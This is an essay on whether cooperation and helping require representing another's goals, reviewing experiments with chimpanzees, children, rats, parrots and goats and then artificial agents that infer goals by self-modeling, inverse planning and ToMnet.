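Wolf and Tomasello instead measured how close chimpanzees and children stayed to a person after watching a video with them. For some participants, the person turned and looked at them just as the video began, so that each could know the other was watching. Children stayed closer to the person after this look. It made no difference for chimpanzees, although in an earlier experiment apes had stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones. How close an animal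 stays is an indirect sign of what it knows, but it is better evidence for a species difference than counting smiles.

### Handing over a stick

Two recent experiments with human partners test more directly whether chimpanzees take account of both parts of a task. In *Chimpanzees demonstrate a behavioural signature of human joint action*, Constable, McEwen and colleagues (2024) had 12 chimpanzees at Edinburgh and Leipzig zoos pass a stick through a window to a person, who used it to push pieces of grape out of a tube for them. The chimpanzees could choose where to pass the stick, and each had 12 trials per experiment. The person varied which hand was available, held a walkie-talkie in one hand, or placed a transparent barrier or a box on one side of the window.

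Chimpanzees shifted the handover towards the person's free or unobstructed hand, although their own half of the task was unobstructed. Avoiding a delay cannot be the only reason, because in the barrier experiment the person waited five seconds before using the stick, wherever it came through, and the chimpanzees got their grapes either way. Constable and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees, like people, plan for the joint task and not only for their own half.

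Some of this could be a habit of putting things into empty hands, since the researchers had first checked that the chimpanzees would pass a stick, and trained those that seldom did. Habit explains less well why the chimpanzees favoured the open side of a barrier when there was an empty hand on each side. But even if habit played no part, the chimpanzees wanted the grapes and needed the person's hand to get them. They may have represented what the person could do, and not only a movement seen from outside, without sharing a goal with the person.

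In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, ten chimpanzees in Edinburgh learned to get a grape from a small see-saw. For five chimpanzees a person tipped the see-saw, and for the other five a falling lever did. The grape then rolled to the chimpanzee's side, and the chimpanzee pulled it in on a strip of paper. Later, the person or lever stopped tipping the see-saw, and the chimpanzees had to do it themselves.

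The two groups did not differ in how well they performed, but the successful chimpanzees who had worked with a person copied the person's action, while those who had seen the lever found other methods. Warren and colleagues suggest that only the first group had represented the partner's action, and warn that too few chimpanzees solved the task to exclude individual differences. Also, only the first group had seen a hand tip the see-saw, so only they had an action to copy. A chimpanzee who had only watched a person tip it for somebody else might have copied the action just as well.

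The chimpanzees also gestured to the experimenter, which counts against the view that chimpanzees never turn to a partner when a task breaks down. But they mostly did so after trying everything they could do alone, so they seem to have treated the partner as a last resort.

### Reaching for the partner's drawer

*Co-representation* means representing a partner's task or action alongside one's own. Psychologists usually measure it with the *joint Simon task*. *To Merge or not* (Miss, Santharuban and colleagues, 2026) used a version for children in which one sound means that the left of two drawers holds a reward and another means the right. Either sound can come from a speaker on either side. People tend to make more mistakes when the sound for the left drawer comes from the right, which is called the *Simon effect*.

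| Condition | Who can open the drawers | Simon effect expected if subjects co-represent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | One child, both drawers | Yes |
| Half | One child, one drawer | No |
| Joint | Two children, one drawer each | Yes |
| Joint-control | Two children, but only one can reach a drawer | No |

The direction of the sound can mislead a child only if the child sees the other drawer as a possible choice. In the joint condition the child has the same job as in the half condition, so if the direction misleads the child again, the child must have come to see the partner's job as part of the task.

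Earlier studies had found co-representation in children of four or five but not in younger ones, which suggested that it requires advanced social understanding. But marmosets, capuchins, macaques and even rats show it. Miss and colleagues recruited 38 children aged two to four in and around Zurich, 30 of whom finished, and compared them with 10 marmosets, 7 capuchins and 7 Tonkean macaques from earlier experiments. Co-representation was strongest in the youngest children, did not depend on their theory of mind or self-control, and was weaker in children than in the monkeys. They conclude that it may be an early default rather than an ability children acquire as they develop.

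Cooperating well in this task requires suppressing the partner's job on one's own turn. Children and marmosets, which raise their young cooperatively, did this most flexibly. Marmosets tended to look at each other between the sound and the first response. Children did too, and they also talked.

Warren and colleagues object to using this task with animals. Both partners get a reward when either answers correctly, so a monkey may reach when it hears its partner's sound because it has learned to associate the sound with food. The joint-control condition does not rule this out, because in that condition the partner cannot earn the monkey a reward.

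Adults also remember what a partner was looking for. The first experiment in *What's Yours Is Mine* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seated 15 pairs of strangers, each pair at one screen. One partner searched crowded displays for animals and the other for plants, and a trial succeeded only if both answered correctly. In a surprise test afterwards, people recognised more of their partner's items than of the other objects on the screen. The result held for inanimate objects and after a three-day delay. When participants in the delayed experiment switched targets after the test, they searched more efficiently.

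Li and colleagues interpret this as preparation for changing roles, which would make it an adult counterpart to what the children in Fletcher's study did. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice. The memory effect may not require a joint goal either, since earlier experiments found something similar when two people sat side by side but did their tasks separately. People can also recognise a picture of a tiger without remembering who was looking for it. The researchers could have asked whose target each picture was to test whether people remember a partner's goal as the partner's.

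### Infants who start from someone else's view

Victoria Southgate's *altercentric hypothesis* proposes that young infants give priority to whatever other people are attending to. Developmental psychologists have long supposed nearly the reverse, that children begin with their own point of view and gradually learn to set it aside. On Southgate's account, young infants have little sense of having a perspective, so they have nothing to set aside. Their own view begins to compete with other people's as self-awareness develops in the second year. In one experiment by her group, eight-month-olds expected an object to be where another person had seen it, even when this conflicted with what they had seen themselves, but twelve-month-olds did not.

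Whether the idea extends to other primates depends on why infants would have such a bias. Human infants are helpless for a long time and can explore little on their own, so attending to what adults attend to may be their best way to learn. In that case, the bias could be specific to humans. But if it comes from a weak sense of self, other primates could share it, and species that never develop much self-awareness might keep it into adulthood. The results from the joint Simon task fit the second explanation, since the effect was strongest in the youngest children and stronger still in monkeys. They are indirect evidence at best, because a monkey can be distracted by its partner's task without putting its partner's view first. Adult chimpanzees certainly do not always put another's view first, since the subordinate chimpanzees in Hare's work kept their rivals' view of the food separate from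 their own.

The hypothesis is also more about what infants notice and remember than about what they think people want. An infant could adopt a woman's view of where a toy is without representing her as wanting it. Altercentrism at eight months is therefore compatible with the finding that 14-month-olds offered an adult crackers even though she had enjoyed the broccoli.

### Merging and keeping apart

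Co-representation may be more egocentric than researchers suggest when they describe it as a merging of self and other. A child who reaches towards the partner's drawer may represent the rule "this sound, that drawer" without representing whose job it is, which would be agent-neutral. The child may instead have taken over the partner's job as its own, which is closer to egocentric. Or the child may represent both jobs and both people, but briefly lose track of whose turn it is. Miss and colleagues allow for this last possibility, and counting mistakes cannot distinguish it from the others.

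Only the third child has anything like a bird's-eye view, and that child errs by momentarily failing to use it. The joint Simon effect does not grow as children become better collaborators, and it is not weaker in monkeys than in humans. Both should be true if the effect measured the format that Tomasello and colleagues had in mind. The effect therefore more likely reflects a failure to separate self and other than an ability to see both from outside, although children could later build a plan with roles from a shared set of rules that are not assigned to either person.

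Merging helps when two people have to do the same thing at the same time, such as lifting a bench. It gets in the way when their parts differ, because the person holding the box must not start cutting. Children's complaints are better evidence that they keep the parts separate. In an experiment by Kachel and colleagues, described by Tomasello, young children protested when a partner did not do her part properly, often saying what she "should" or "must" do. To complain in this way, a child has to represent a job as the partner's rather than the child's own, within an activity they share. Chimpanzees in experiments almost never protest in this way, but they also communicate very little with their partners about anything else.

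## Whether cooperation requires representing others' goals as theirs

The first premise of the argument from helping to human-like cooperation is that nobody can help another agent instrumentally without an other-centred representation of that agent's goal. Even if this is true, cooperation in general needs such representations only if all cooperation involves helping, and it does not. A child who complains that a partner is not doing her part has to know which part is the partner's, but most cooperation demands less than this.

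| Form of cooperation | Example | Simplest representation that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit | Two people bail out the boat they are sitting in | The effect of the other's bailing on one's own dry feet |
| Coordination | Two people in a narrow corridor step to opposite sides | Where the other is about to go |
| Reciprocity | A woman lends a ladder to a neighbour who once lent her a drill | A memory of having received help |
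| Helping | An observer hands over a stick | The stick in the other's hand, as an outcome worth bringing about |
| Joint action | Two people plan how to get a table through a door, one lifting and one steering | A goal the two have in common, and who does what |

Rats can cooperate for mutual benefit, coordinate their actions and reciprocate help. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) reviews several such experiments, including a game in which two rats each had a lever. If neither pressed, each got one food pellet. If both pressed, neither got anything, and if only one pressed, it got five pellets and the other got none. In a single round, a rat never gets fewer pellets by pressing, so holding back makes sense only if pressing now would lead the partner to press later. Rats did learn to hold back, but they could have learned this from the pellets they received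 themselves, without any idea that the partner wanted pellets too. In other experiments, pairs learned to synchronize their actions for a shared reward, and rats gave more help after receiving more help.

Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021), in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, attribute many cooperative behaviours in humans and other animals to kinship, cooperative breeding and reciprocity. These mostly explain why cooperation evolved. Natural selection can favour cooperation in animals that lack a rich understanding of what others want, though an animal that favours its kin might still have such an understanding.

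Insects are the extreme case. Ants and honeybees forage, build and defend their nests together, but few people would think a worker has any idea what its nestmates want. Kopp and colleagues exclude the inflexible, largely inherited behaviour of such species from prosocial behaviour, which is reasonable if prosocial behaviour has to be intentional. Excluding it from cooperation as well would make the claim that cooperation requires goal representation true only by definition.

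Helping is a better test of the first premise, because the helper's action has to suit someone else's situation. Experimenters have looked for helping in animals much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are.

### Opening a tube

Rats that free trapped companions behave much like ants that free snared nestmates, according to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue among ants. Both dig at and bite whatever holds the victim. In the first experiment of this kind with rats, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011, *Helping a cagemate in need*) shut one rat in a tube and let its cagemate roam around it. The free rat could open the tube by tipping the door aside. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control conditions, in which the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

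The rats took about a week to learn to open the door. At first they froze when it fell over, but later they opened it the same way each time and were no longer startled. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reasonably conclude that the rats opened the door on purpose, but it is much less clear what they were trying to achieve.

A free rat might open the door just to have company. To test this, the researchers attached the tube to a separate arena, so that a released rat could not join the one that had released it. Nine rats kept opening the door for about a month when the tube held a cagemate, but gradually stopped when it was empty. Four of the nine started with the empty tube, stopped opening it, and began again when it held a cagemate, so they were not just repeating a habit.

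All nine rats, however, had already spent 12 days in the original arrangement, where opening the door did bring them a companion. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which rats without this experience did not keep opening the door when the trapped rat escaped to a more distant chamber. Company therefore seems to matter at least while rats are learning to open the door.

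The tube itself may also attract rats, since they are burrowing animals. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in a tube for most of four 20-minute sessions, then left it open for a fifth. The rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict, as did rats that had never been locked in. Rats may hate being locked in a tube and still like an open one, but if they had found confinement very unpleasant, they should have kept away. According to *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that have repeatedly freed a companion go on opening the box when it is empty. But interest in tubes doesn't explain everything. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door, and the rats still opened it more often and sooner when a cagemate was inside.

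The best-known part of the 2011 experiment added a second tube containing five chocolate chips. *Animal empathy reconsidered* discusses a simplified case based on it, in which a hungry rat frees its companion before going for the chocolate. In the actual experiment, rats opened the two tubes about equally fast. On average, the free rat ate 3.5 chips and the rat it released ate 1.5, whereas rats with no companion ate nearly all five. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this sharing, but under Kopp and colleagues' criteria it counts as sharing only if the free rat controlled the chips.

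Even the most generous interpretation of these results does not require the free rat to represent the trapped rat as having a goal. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that rats act to end distress, either the trapped rat's or their own. A rat that wants to end its own distress may represent the other only as the cause of it. If it wants to end its companion's distress, its concern is other-centred, but it need only be concerned with how the companion feels, not with what the companion is trying to do. The experiment could not have distinguished a response to the companion's distress from a response to its goal, because opening the door is the right response to both. If Nugroho and colleagues are right that rats do not much mind the tube, the trapped rat may not even have been trying to get out.

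### Tokens through a hole

Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020) gave parrots a task in which the recipient clearly needed help. They first taught eight African grey parrots and six blue-headed macaws to trade metal rings for pieces of walnut. Two birds then sat in adjacent compartments. One had rings but could not trade them because a cover blocked its hole to the experimenter. The other had an open trading hole but no rings. The first bird could pass rings to the second through a hole between the compartments.

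Brucks and von Bayern report, in answers for journalists published by the Max Planck Society, that seven of the eight greys passed rings in their first trial, before they could know that they would later swap roles. Why Evolution Is True's *Grey parrots show altruistic food-sharing behavior in the lab* (2020) quotes the paper as finding that 82.6 per cent of the rings greys handed directly to a neighbour were passed when the neighbour could trade them, and 15.5 per cent when both birds' trading holes were blocked. The greys also passed few rings into an empty compartment with an open trading hole, so they were not just moving rings towards the place where rings earn food.

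This result is easier to interpret than the one with rats, but begging could confound the comparison with the blocked neighbour. Some recipients begged with soft noises, but only when they could trade, so a grey that gives rings to any begging neighbour would look as if it understood when rings were useful. Begging is less likely to explain the first trials if the recipients had not yet learned to beg for rings. Testing silent recipients would show whether greys still give rings selectively without begging.

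The greys also had reasons of their own to be generous. According to The Conversation, the birds swapped roles after each trial, and greys gave more to partners who had given them more. They also favoured friends. The macaws passed few rings, although they could not trade the rings themselves and so gained nothing by keeping them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they mostly just dropped the rings on the floor of the partner's compartment.

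Even if the greys understood their neighbour's situation, they could have picked the right action by projecting their own goal onto the neighbour. Every bird in the experiment liked walnuts and had traded rings for them, so a grey only had to assume that its neighbour wanted what it wanted. Some Goffin's cockatoos have passed a harder test in which they had to choose a tool for a partner. According to *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, the bird must know what each tool is for, recognise which one the partner needs now, pick it out from several objects, and want to help. A bird can meet the first three requirements by considering which tool it would use in the partner's place, as could the chimpanzees in Kyoto that chose between a stick and a straw.

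### Pasta from a tree

A study of goats shows why such experiments need to be scored carefully. In *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025) built a "Fake Apple Tree", a pivoting arm with a platform at one end and a dispenser of raw pasta at the other. When a goat stood on the platform, the dispenser came down within another goat's reach. Ten of the 12 dwarf goats learned to push the platform down without human training.

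The researchers counted a push as selfish if the goat headed for the dispenser within five seconds of stepping off, and as prosocial otherwise. Of 1,581 pushes, 1,044 were selfish. Goats pushed more often when the dispenser contained pasta, and prosocial pushes lasted longer than selfish ones, which would give a partner more time to eat.

The control session gives reason to doubt that the pushes labelled prosocial were meant to help. The model estimated that about 53 per cent of pushes were prosocial when the dispenser was empty, a higher share than when the dispenser held food. It counts a goat that has no reason to go to the dispenser as prosocial, whatever the goat was doing on the platform. Goats may also walk elsewhere after long pushes because their partner has had time to finish the pasta. The donor got some food itself in 12.9 per cent of cases, which could be often enough to keep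 a selfish goat trying.

Pahl and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the goats' motives, and mention play and exploration as further possibilities. The selfish pushes are more interesting for the first premise. A goat that tries to get pasta but arrives too late still feeds its partner, and so contributes a little to the partner's welfare while representing, as far as anyone can tell, only its own goal.

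### Keeping the lid up

Chimpanzees can also sustain a resource that they all want. In *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026) gave 15 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo a pool of yoghurt under a transparent lid. Sticks, one for each chimpanzee present, held the lid open and were also the only tools for dipping into the yoghurt. If the chimpanzees took all the sticks, the lid sank over about ten seconds and they could no longer reach the yoghurt. To keep it open, at least one chimpanzee had to leave a stick in place and temporarily go without.

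Groups of four kept the pool open for an average of 168 seconds and pairs for 70. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Four sticks take longer to remove than two, but this explains only part of the difference. Groups of four took about 38 seconds longer than pairs to remove the last stick when there was no lid, and about 109 seconds longer when there was one. The lid clearly affected when groups of four took the last stick, but its effect on pairs was small and might have been due to chance.

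Groups of four tended to last longer if their members often sat close together in daily life, which the researchers used as a measure of social tolerance. They also tended to last longer when the dominant chimpanzee held sticks for a smaller share of the time. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and the researchers added the second analysis afterwards. But tolerance matters in other tasks too. When chimpanzees at a sanctuary could press a button to let others drink from a juice fountain, those in more tolerant groups helped the others more.

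Koomen and Herrmann (2018), in *Chimpanzees overcome the tragedy of the commons with dominance*, found that pairs of chimpanzees kept a supply of juice going longest when one took most of it and the other held back. Six-year-olds solved a similar problem about as often, but their successful pairs talked, made rules and divided the rewards more equally.

A subordinate that keeps away from a dominant's juice need only represent what would happen to it if it approached. The chimpanzee that leaves the last stick in the yoghurt is harder to explain because it preserves a meal that others are eating. It might leave the stick for their sake, to keep the pool open until someone puts another stick back, or because it has learned that taking the last stick ends the session's yoghurt. Sutherland and colleagues leave the motive open. Whatever the motive, group size and relationships within the group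 influenced how long the yoghurt lasted, although the same individuals presumably understood as much about one another's goals in pairs as in fours.

### Sharing a plan

Joint action is the form of cooperation that most plausibly requires partners to represent one another's goals. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention when their individual intentions are suitably related and their plans fit together. If two people plan to carry a table out through different doors, they do not yet have a shared plan, and each must know what the other intends in order to notice the problem.

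Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, applies this account to the chimpanzees that hunt monkeys in the Taï forest. Critics have argued that sharing intentions requires conceptual thought, which chimpanzees may lack. Kaufmann replies that a chimpanzee could represent its own future part in the hunt, and another's, without concepts or language. On this view, joint action is less demanding, but a hunter must still represent what the other hunters are going to do. Kaufmann acknowledges that it is disputed whether the chimpanzees share a plan at all. If they do not, the hunt is coordination and requires less of them.

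Human cooperation may be unusual for reasons other than how people represent each other's goals. Zoh and colleagues emphasise that people cooperate with strangers who will never repay them and enforce rules even when someone else is the victim. Children as young as three will give something up to punish a person who has wronged a third party, whereas chimpanzees in experiments punish only those who have wronged the chimpanzees themselves. A child who enforces a rule has to know what the other person ought to do, which may be the opposite of what that person wants. People who give blood, which Kopp and colleagues mention as an anonymous kindness, usually have no particular recipient in mind. They represent an outcome as worth bringing about, and a hospital determines who needs the blood.

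People can therefore do some things together without other-centred goal representation, but they may still need it to plan together and to give some kinds of help.

### What helpers and rivals both know

An observer who knows that a woman wants a stick could hand it to her, hide it, or ask what she would pay for it. Knowing her goal makes each of these easier but gives the observer no reason to prefer one to another.

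Spite is the clearest example of uncooperative behavior that requires representing another person's goal as theirs. Competitors may only need to know how a rival affects their own chances, but someone who has no use for a stick and hides it purely to frustrate a woman has to know that she wants it. Helping her would require the same information, with a different motive. Deception can require it too, since a false trail works only if it seems to lead to something the victim is after.

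A simple experiment with rats shows that motives can vary while knowledge stays the same. In the experiment, which Charron and colleagues describe, a rat could press either of two levers for food, one of which also gave its neighbour an electric shock. Rats pressed the harmful lever less once it began to deliver shocks, but their reluctance weakened when it gave three pellets and the harmless lever gave one. The rats had learned nothing new about the neighbour, but sparing it now meant giving up two pellets.

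If other-centred representation is not sufficient for helping, an animal's failure to help is poor evidence that it lacks the representation. Kaufmann similarly criticises researchers on joint action for inferring that chimpanzees lack an ability from their lack of interest in certain group activities.

Failure to help is poor evidence that an animal doesn't represent others' goals as theirs, but how poor depends on the test. Let *h* be the probability that an animal with the representation would help in a given test, and *c* the probability that an animal without it would appear to help, through contagion, habit or an interest in the apparatus. A failure to help then multiplies the odds that the animal lacks the representation by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 9.5, and the failure is informative. If *h* is 0.2, with the same *c*, they rise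 by a factor of only about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but the zoo chimpanzees kept their tools even when giving one up would have earned them grapes, which suggests that *h* can be very low.

Studies of birds give a more direct reason for caution, because the same species can pass one test and fail another. In *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019) let greys choose between a token that earned food for both birds and one that earned food only for the chooser. The greys did not favour their partner when one bird stayed in the role of chooser. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, they did not seem to understand what the choices led to. The experiment with the rings is evidence against concluding from this result that greys cannot grasp what a neighbour wants.

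Crows and their relatives show the same pattern. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that neither species gave a partner tokens. Yet Pahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which azure-winged magpies were willing to feed their group by landing on a perch attached to a see-saw. The ravens in *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* were expert traders and exchanged an average of 27 of their 30 tokens when they could get the food themselves. When only another raven could have used the tokens, one bird passed two and the others passed none. They buried the tokens in the sand half the time. The ravens evidently valued the tokens and might have kept them for that reason, whatever they knew about their partners.

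The experiments do not show that chimpanzees never help one another, and even if they did, chimpanzees might still be able to represent one another's goals.

### Help that depends on knowing whose goal it is

The first premise is not true of all instrumental helping. A toddler may hand over a crayon because seeing someone reach for it makes the toddler want to complete the reach. A parrot may give its neighbour what it would want for itself, and a machine can help a person without inferring any goal, for instance by keeping the person's options open. But each of these methods fails in some situations. Habits and familiar cues don't help in a new situation. Projection fails when the helper and the recipient want different things. Representing an outcome without representing who wants it fails when two people want incompatible things, or when one of them changes her mind and the other does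 not.

A more defensible premise is that an agent needs other-centred representations to help flexibly, in new situations, with goals that it does not share and that may conflict with one another. Someone who coaches a colleague for a debate in the morning and her opponent in the afternoon has to remember who is arguing for what, but doesn't have to agree with either. The premise also has to assume that the helper works without constant instructions, because an assistant who only carries out each request as it arrives can serve both debaters and forget each request once it is done.

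This premise covers much less of cooperation than the original one, but it includes a kind of help people often give. It also explains why the animal experiments leave the question open, since the rats, parrots and goats had partners whose needs were simple and familiar, and no helper had two partners who wanted opposite things.

### An experiment that could refute it

Suppose one partner gets juice only when a shutter is up, and another only when it is down. A third animal, the potential helper, gets nothing either way. It first watches each partner move the shutter to the position that gives that partner juice. The experimenters then leave the shutter halfway, out of both partners' reach, and give the potential helper a new way to move it. The partners come in one at a time, behind a screen that stops them from reaching, calling or begging.

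An animal that wants to help and knows which partner wants what should raise the shutter for one partner and lower it for the other from the first few trials. It should leave the shutter alone when no partner is there. If it simply preferred one position, it would succeed with only one partner. Projecting its own goals onto its partners would work no better, because it has no use for the juice in either position and could at best guess. Copying whatever it saw last would also fail if the experimenters varied the order.

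Success alone would not prove that the potential helper represented the partners' goals. It might have learned two rules, *up* when this animal is here and *down* when that one is, without representing either partner as wanting anything. The experimenters would need a second test in which the partners can reach the shutter themselves and the potential helper only watches. Eye-tracking could show whether it expects each partner to move the shutter in the direction that gets that partner its juice, including after one of them has learned to get its juice from the opposite position.

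It would be strong evidence against the revised premise if animals consistently gave each partner the right help but showed no such expectations in the looking test, provided that the same animals anticipated others' actions in simpler scenes. Without that check, the looking test might just be too hard for them. Correct expectations without help would not count against the premise, since an animal can know what both partners want and have no interest in getting it for them.

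## How artificial agents infer another agent's goal

Researchers who build an artificial agent choose how it infers another agent's goal and can see which mistakes that method produces. With an animal, they can only guess the method from its behaviour. Some artificial agents interpret another agent's actions by working out which goal would have led them to act the same way. Others keep a separate model of the other agent's goals, beliefs and abilities. Researchers first tested both methods in small simulated worlds, where a goal may be just a coloured square. They now also test whether language models can infer goals from plans, requests and past choices.

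### Using oneself as the model

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) called the first method *Self Other-Modeling*. Their agents learned simple games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for good results. Each agent's neural network took in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal. The network output a *policy*, a probability for each possible move.

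At the start of a game, the agent treats all the other player's possible goals as equally likely. When the other player moves, the agent runs its own network as if it were in that player's place, with the two players' goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess about the other player's goal to make the network more likely to produce the move it just saw. After about ten such adjustments, it uses the goal that looks most likely to choose its own next move. Only the guess changes during a game, and the network learns from the rewards afterwards.

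In one game, two agents moved around a grid with 12 coins in three colours. Each agent was assigned a colour hidden from the other. Both gained points when either collected a coin in one of their two colours, and both lost points when either collected a coin in the third. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour, though they still favoured their own. Two rival designs, which did not explicitly infer the partner's goal, collected those two colours equally often. They still learned to predict the partner's next move correctly about half the time, so an agent can apparently predict many of a partner's moves without learning its goal.

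Inferring a goal was just as useful against a rival. In a second game, only one of two agents could collect the ingredients for its recipe, and agents using Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the other designs. In a third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while its partner went through. The agent on the switch could work out which door its partner needed by using its own policy, but only because every agent had learned both roles. Children, but not chimpanzees, got a similar benefit from having played a partner's role. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

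This method is only partly egocentric. The agent assumes that the other player pursues a goal the same way it would. But its guess about what that goal is starts out neutral, and it updates the guess from the other's moves, regardless of what it wants itself, so the resulting representation is other-centred. Raileanu and colleagues left modelling players who pursue goals differently from the agent to later work.

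### Tea or coffee

In *inverse planning*, the observer works backwards from an action to the goal that would make it sensible. It lists the goals the other agent might have and gives each one a *prior*, the probability it assigns before seeing the other do anything. For each goal, it then works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as the other has just acted. Bayes' rule combines the two:

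P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to one. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) calculates the middle term as P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q), where Q is the value of the action to an agent with that goal and β represents how reliably the agent picks its best action. If β is zero, the agent acts at random and the observer can't learn anything about its goal from its actions. A single step can make the observer almost certain of the goal when β is high.

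Suppose a woman in a shared kitchen opens the left of two cupboards. She would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.2 if she wanted coffee. An observer that gives the two goals equal priors gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for tea and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for coffee. The probability that she wants tea is therefore 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8.

Another observer sees the same step, but it prefers coffee and assumes that other people do too, so it gives coffee a prior of 0.9. It applies the same rule correctly and gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for tea and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for coffee, which makes the probability of tea 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. It therefore fetches coffee for someone who probably wants tea.

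An observer can also project its habits. Suppose a third observer has no expectation about what she wants, but keeps its own coffee on the left and its tea on the right, and assumes that she does the same. It then gets the probabilities of her step the wrong way round. The table shows how likely each observer thinks tea is if she goes on to take further steps that point to tea as strongly as the first, and the third observer misreads all of them:

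| Observer | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, knows her habits | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Projects its own goal | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Projects its own habits | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

An observer that assumes another agent shares its goal can correct the mistake by watching more of the agent's moves. But if it assumes the other agent would pursue a goal the same way it would, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong answer. Self Other-Modeling is prone to this second error because it treats all goals as equally likely at first but interprets every move through the observer's own policy.

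### When projection helps

Projection can still be the better method when the observer has seen little and the other agent is similar to it. Suppose each observer must guess which drink a person wants after seeing one step, and that opening the right cupboard is as strong evidence for coffee as opening the left one is for tea. The observer with equal priors follows this evidence and is right 80 per cent of the time. The observer that projects its own goal always guesses coffee, because one step is never enough to change its guess. If more than 80 per cent of the people who use the kitchen want coffee, the projecting observer is right more often. But it is wrong about every tea drinker, which its average accuracy does not show.

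Projecting its own habits onto another agent is also practical, because an agent has plenty of experience with its own policy and may have none with a stranger's. Self Other-Modeling, for example, needs no second network to represent the other player. Projection works well between copies of the same program, but less well between a robot and a person who cannot lift what the robot can.

An observer without much evidence can also base its prior on the other agent's circumstances. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) assumes that agents are more likely to adopt goals they can reach with less effort, so a goal that takes twice as much effort gets half the prior probability. This assumption may be wrong about a particular agent, but the error doesn't depend on what the observer wants.

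### People who plan badly

A helper mostly meets people whose plans are going wrong, and simple inverse planning has difficulty inferring their goals. An observer that expects near-perfect planning will treat a detour or failed attempt as evidence that the person wants something else. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead modelled agents that plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their method inferred goals accurately even from actions that involved failure and backtracking, and did better than methods without such a model.

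*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also models agents that are mistaken about their goal or make errors when carrying out a plan. It still assumes that the agent and the observer share a model of their surroundings. To understand someone who looks for chocolate in the wrong place, an observer must drop this assumption too and represent what the person believes.

The observer's list of possible goals can also be too short. An observer who considers only tea and coffee will never conclude that the woman is looking for the sugar. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) deals with this by having the observer propose new goals based on the actions it sees, then test them with inverse planning. In one example, an agent is building a word out of lettered blocks. When it puts *i* on *n*, the observer proposes "pink", but the agent then puts *t* on *p*, a move not needed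 to spell that word.

### Learning what others are like

In all these versions of inverse planning, a programmer decides in advance how agents turn goals into actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to learn this from the behaviour of many simulated agents. Their network, ToMnet, has one part that summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, a second that summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third that uses both summaries to predict what it will do next.

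In one experiment, each agent moved through small mazes containing four objects and had its own favourite among them. Some agents were heavily penalised for moving. If an agent had once taken a long route to an object, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have been saving effort. The network made this distinction correctly without being programmed to do so.

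The ToMnet also learned to account for differences in ability. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained some agents that were blind, some that could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some that could both see and remember. The ToMnet inferred an agent's type from its past behaviour and predicted its route accordingly. It also passed a version of the false-belief test, in which an agent's favourite object sometimes moved while the agent could not see it.

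ToMnet bases its predictions on the agents it was trained on, rather than on an assumption that others resemble itself. Its predictions about new agents were best when they came from a population it had already seen. It can therefore misjudge unfamiliar agents in much the same way as the observer in the kitchen. That observer's prior of 0.9 for coffee could have come from years among coffee drinkers rather than from its own taste, in which case the error would be the same but not egocentric.

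ToMnet only observed other agents and did not have to act on its predictions. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts ToMnet's design for teams, where an agent can plan its own actions using predictions about its teammates, such as which objects they are likely to pick up.

### Two ways to show an agent the room

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* also concerns agents that have to act, and is one of the few studies of artificial agents to compare egocentric and allocentric views directly. It simulates a simplified version of Hare's experiments, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The simulated subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see, and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. Some agents receive an allocentric view, like that from a fixed overhead camera. Others receive an egocentric view, in which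 everything shifts and turns as the agent moves.

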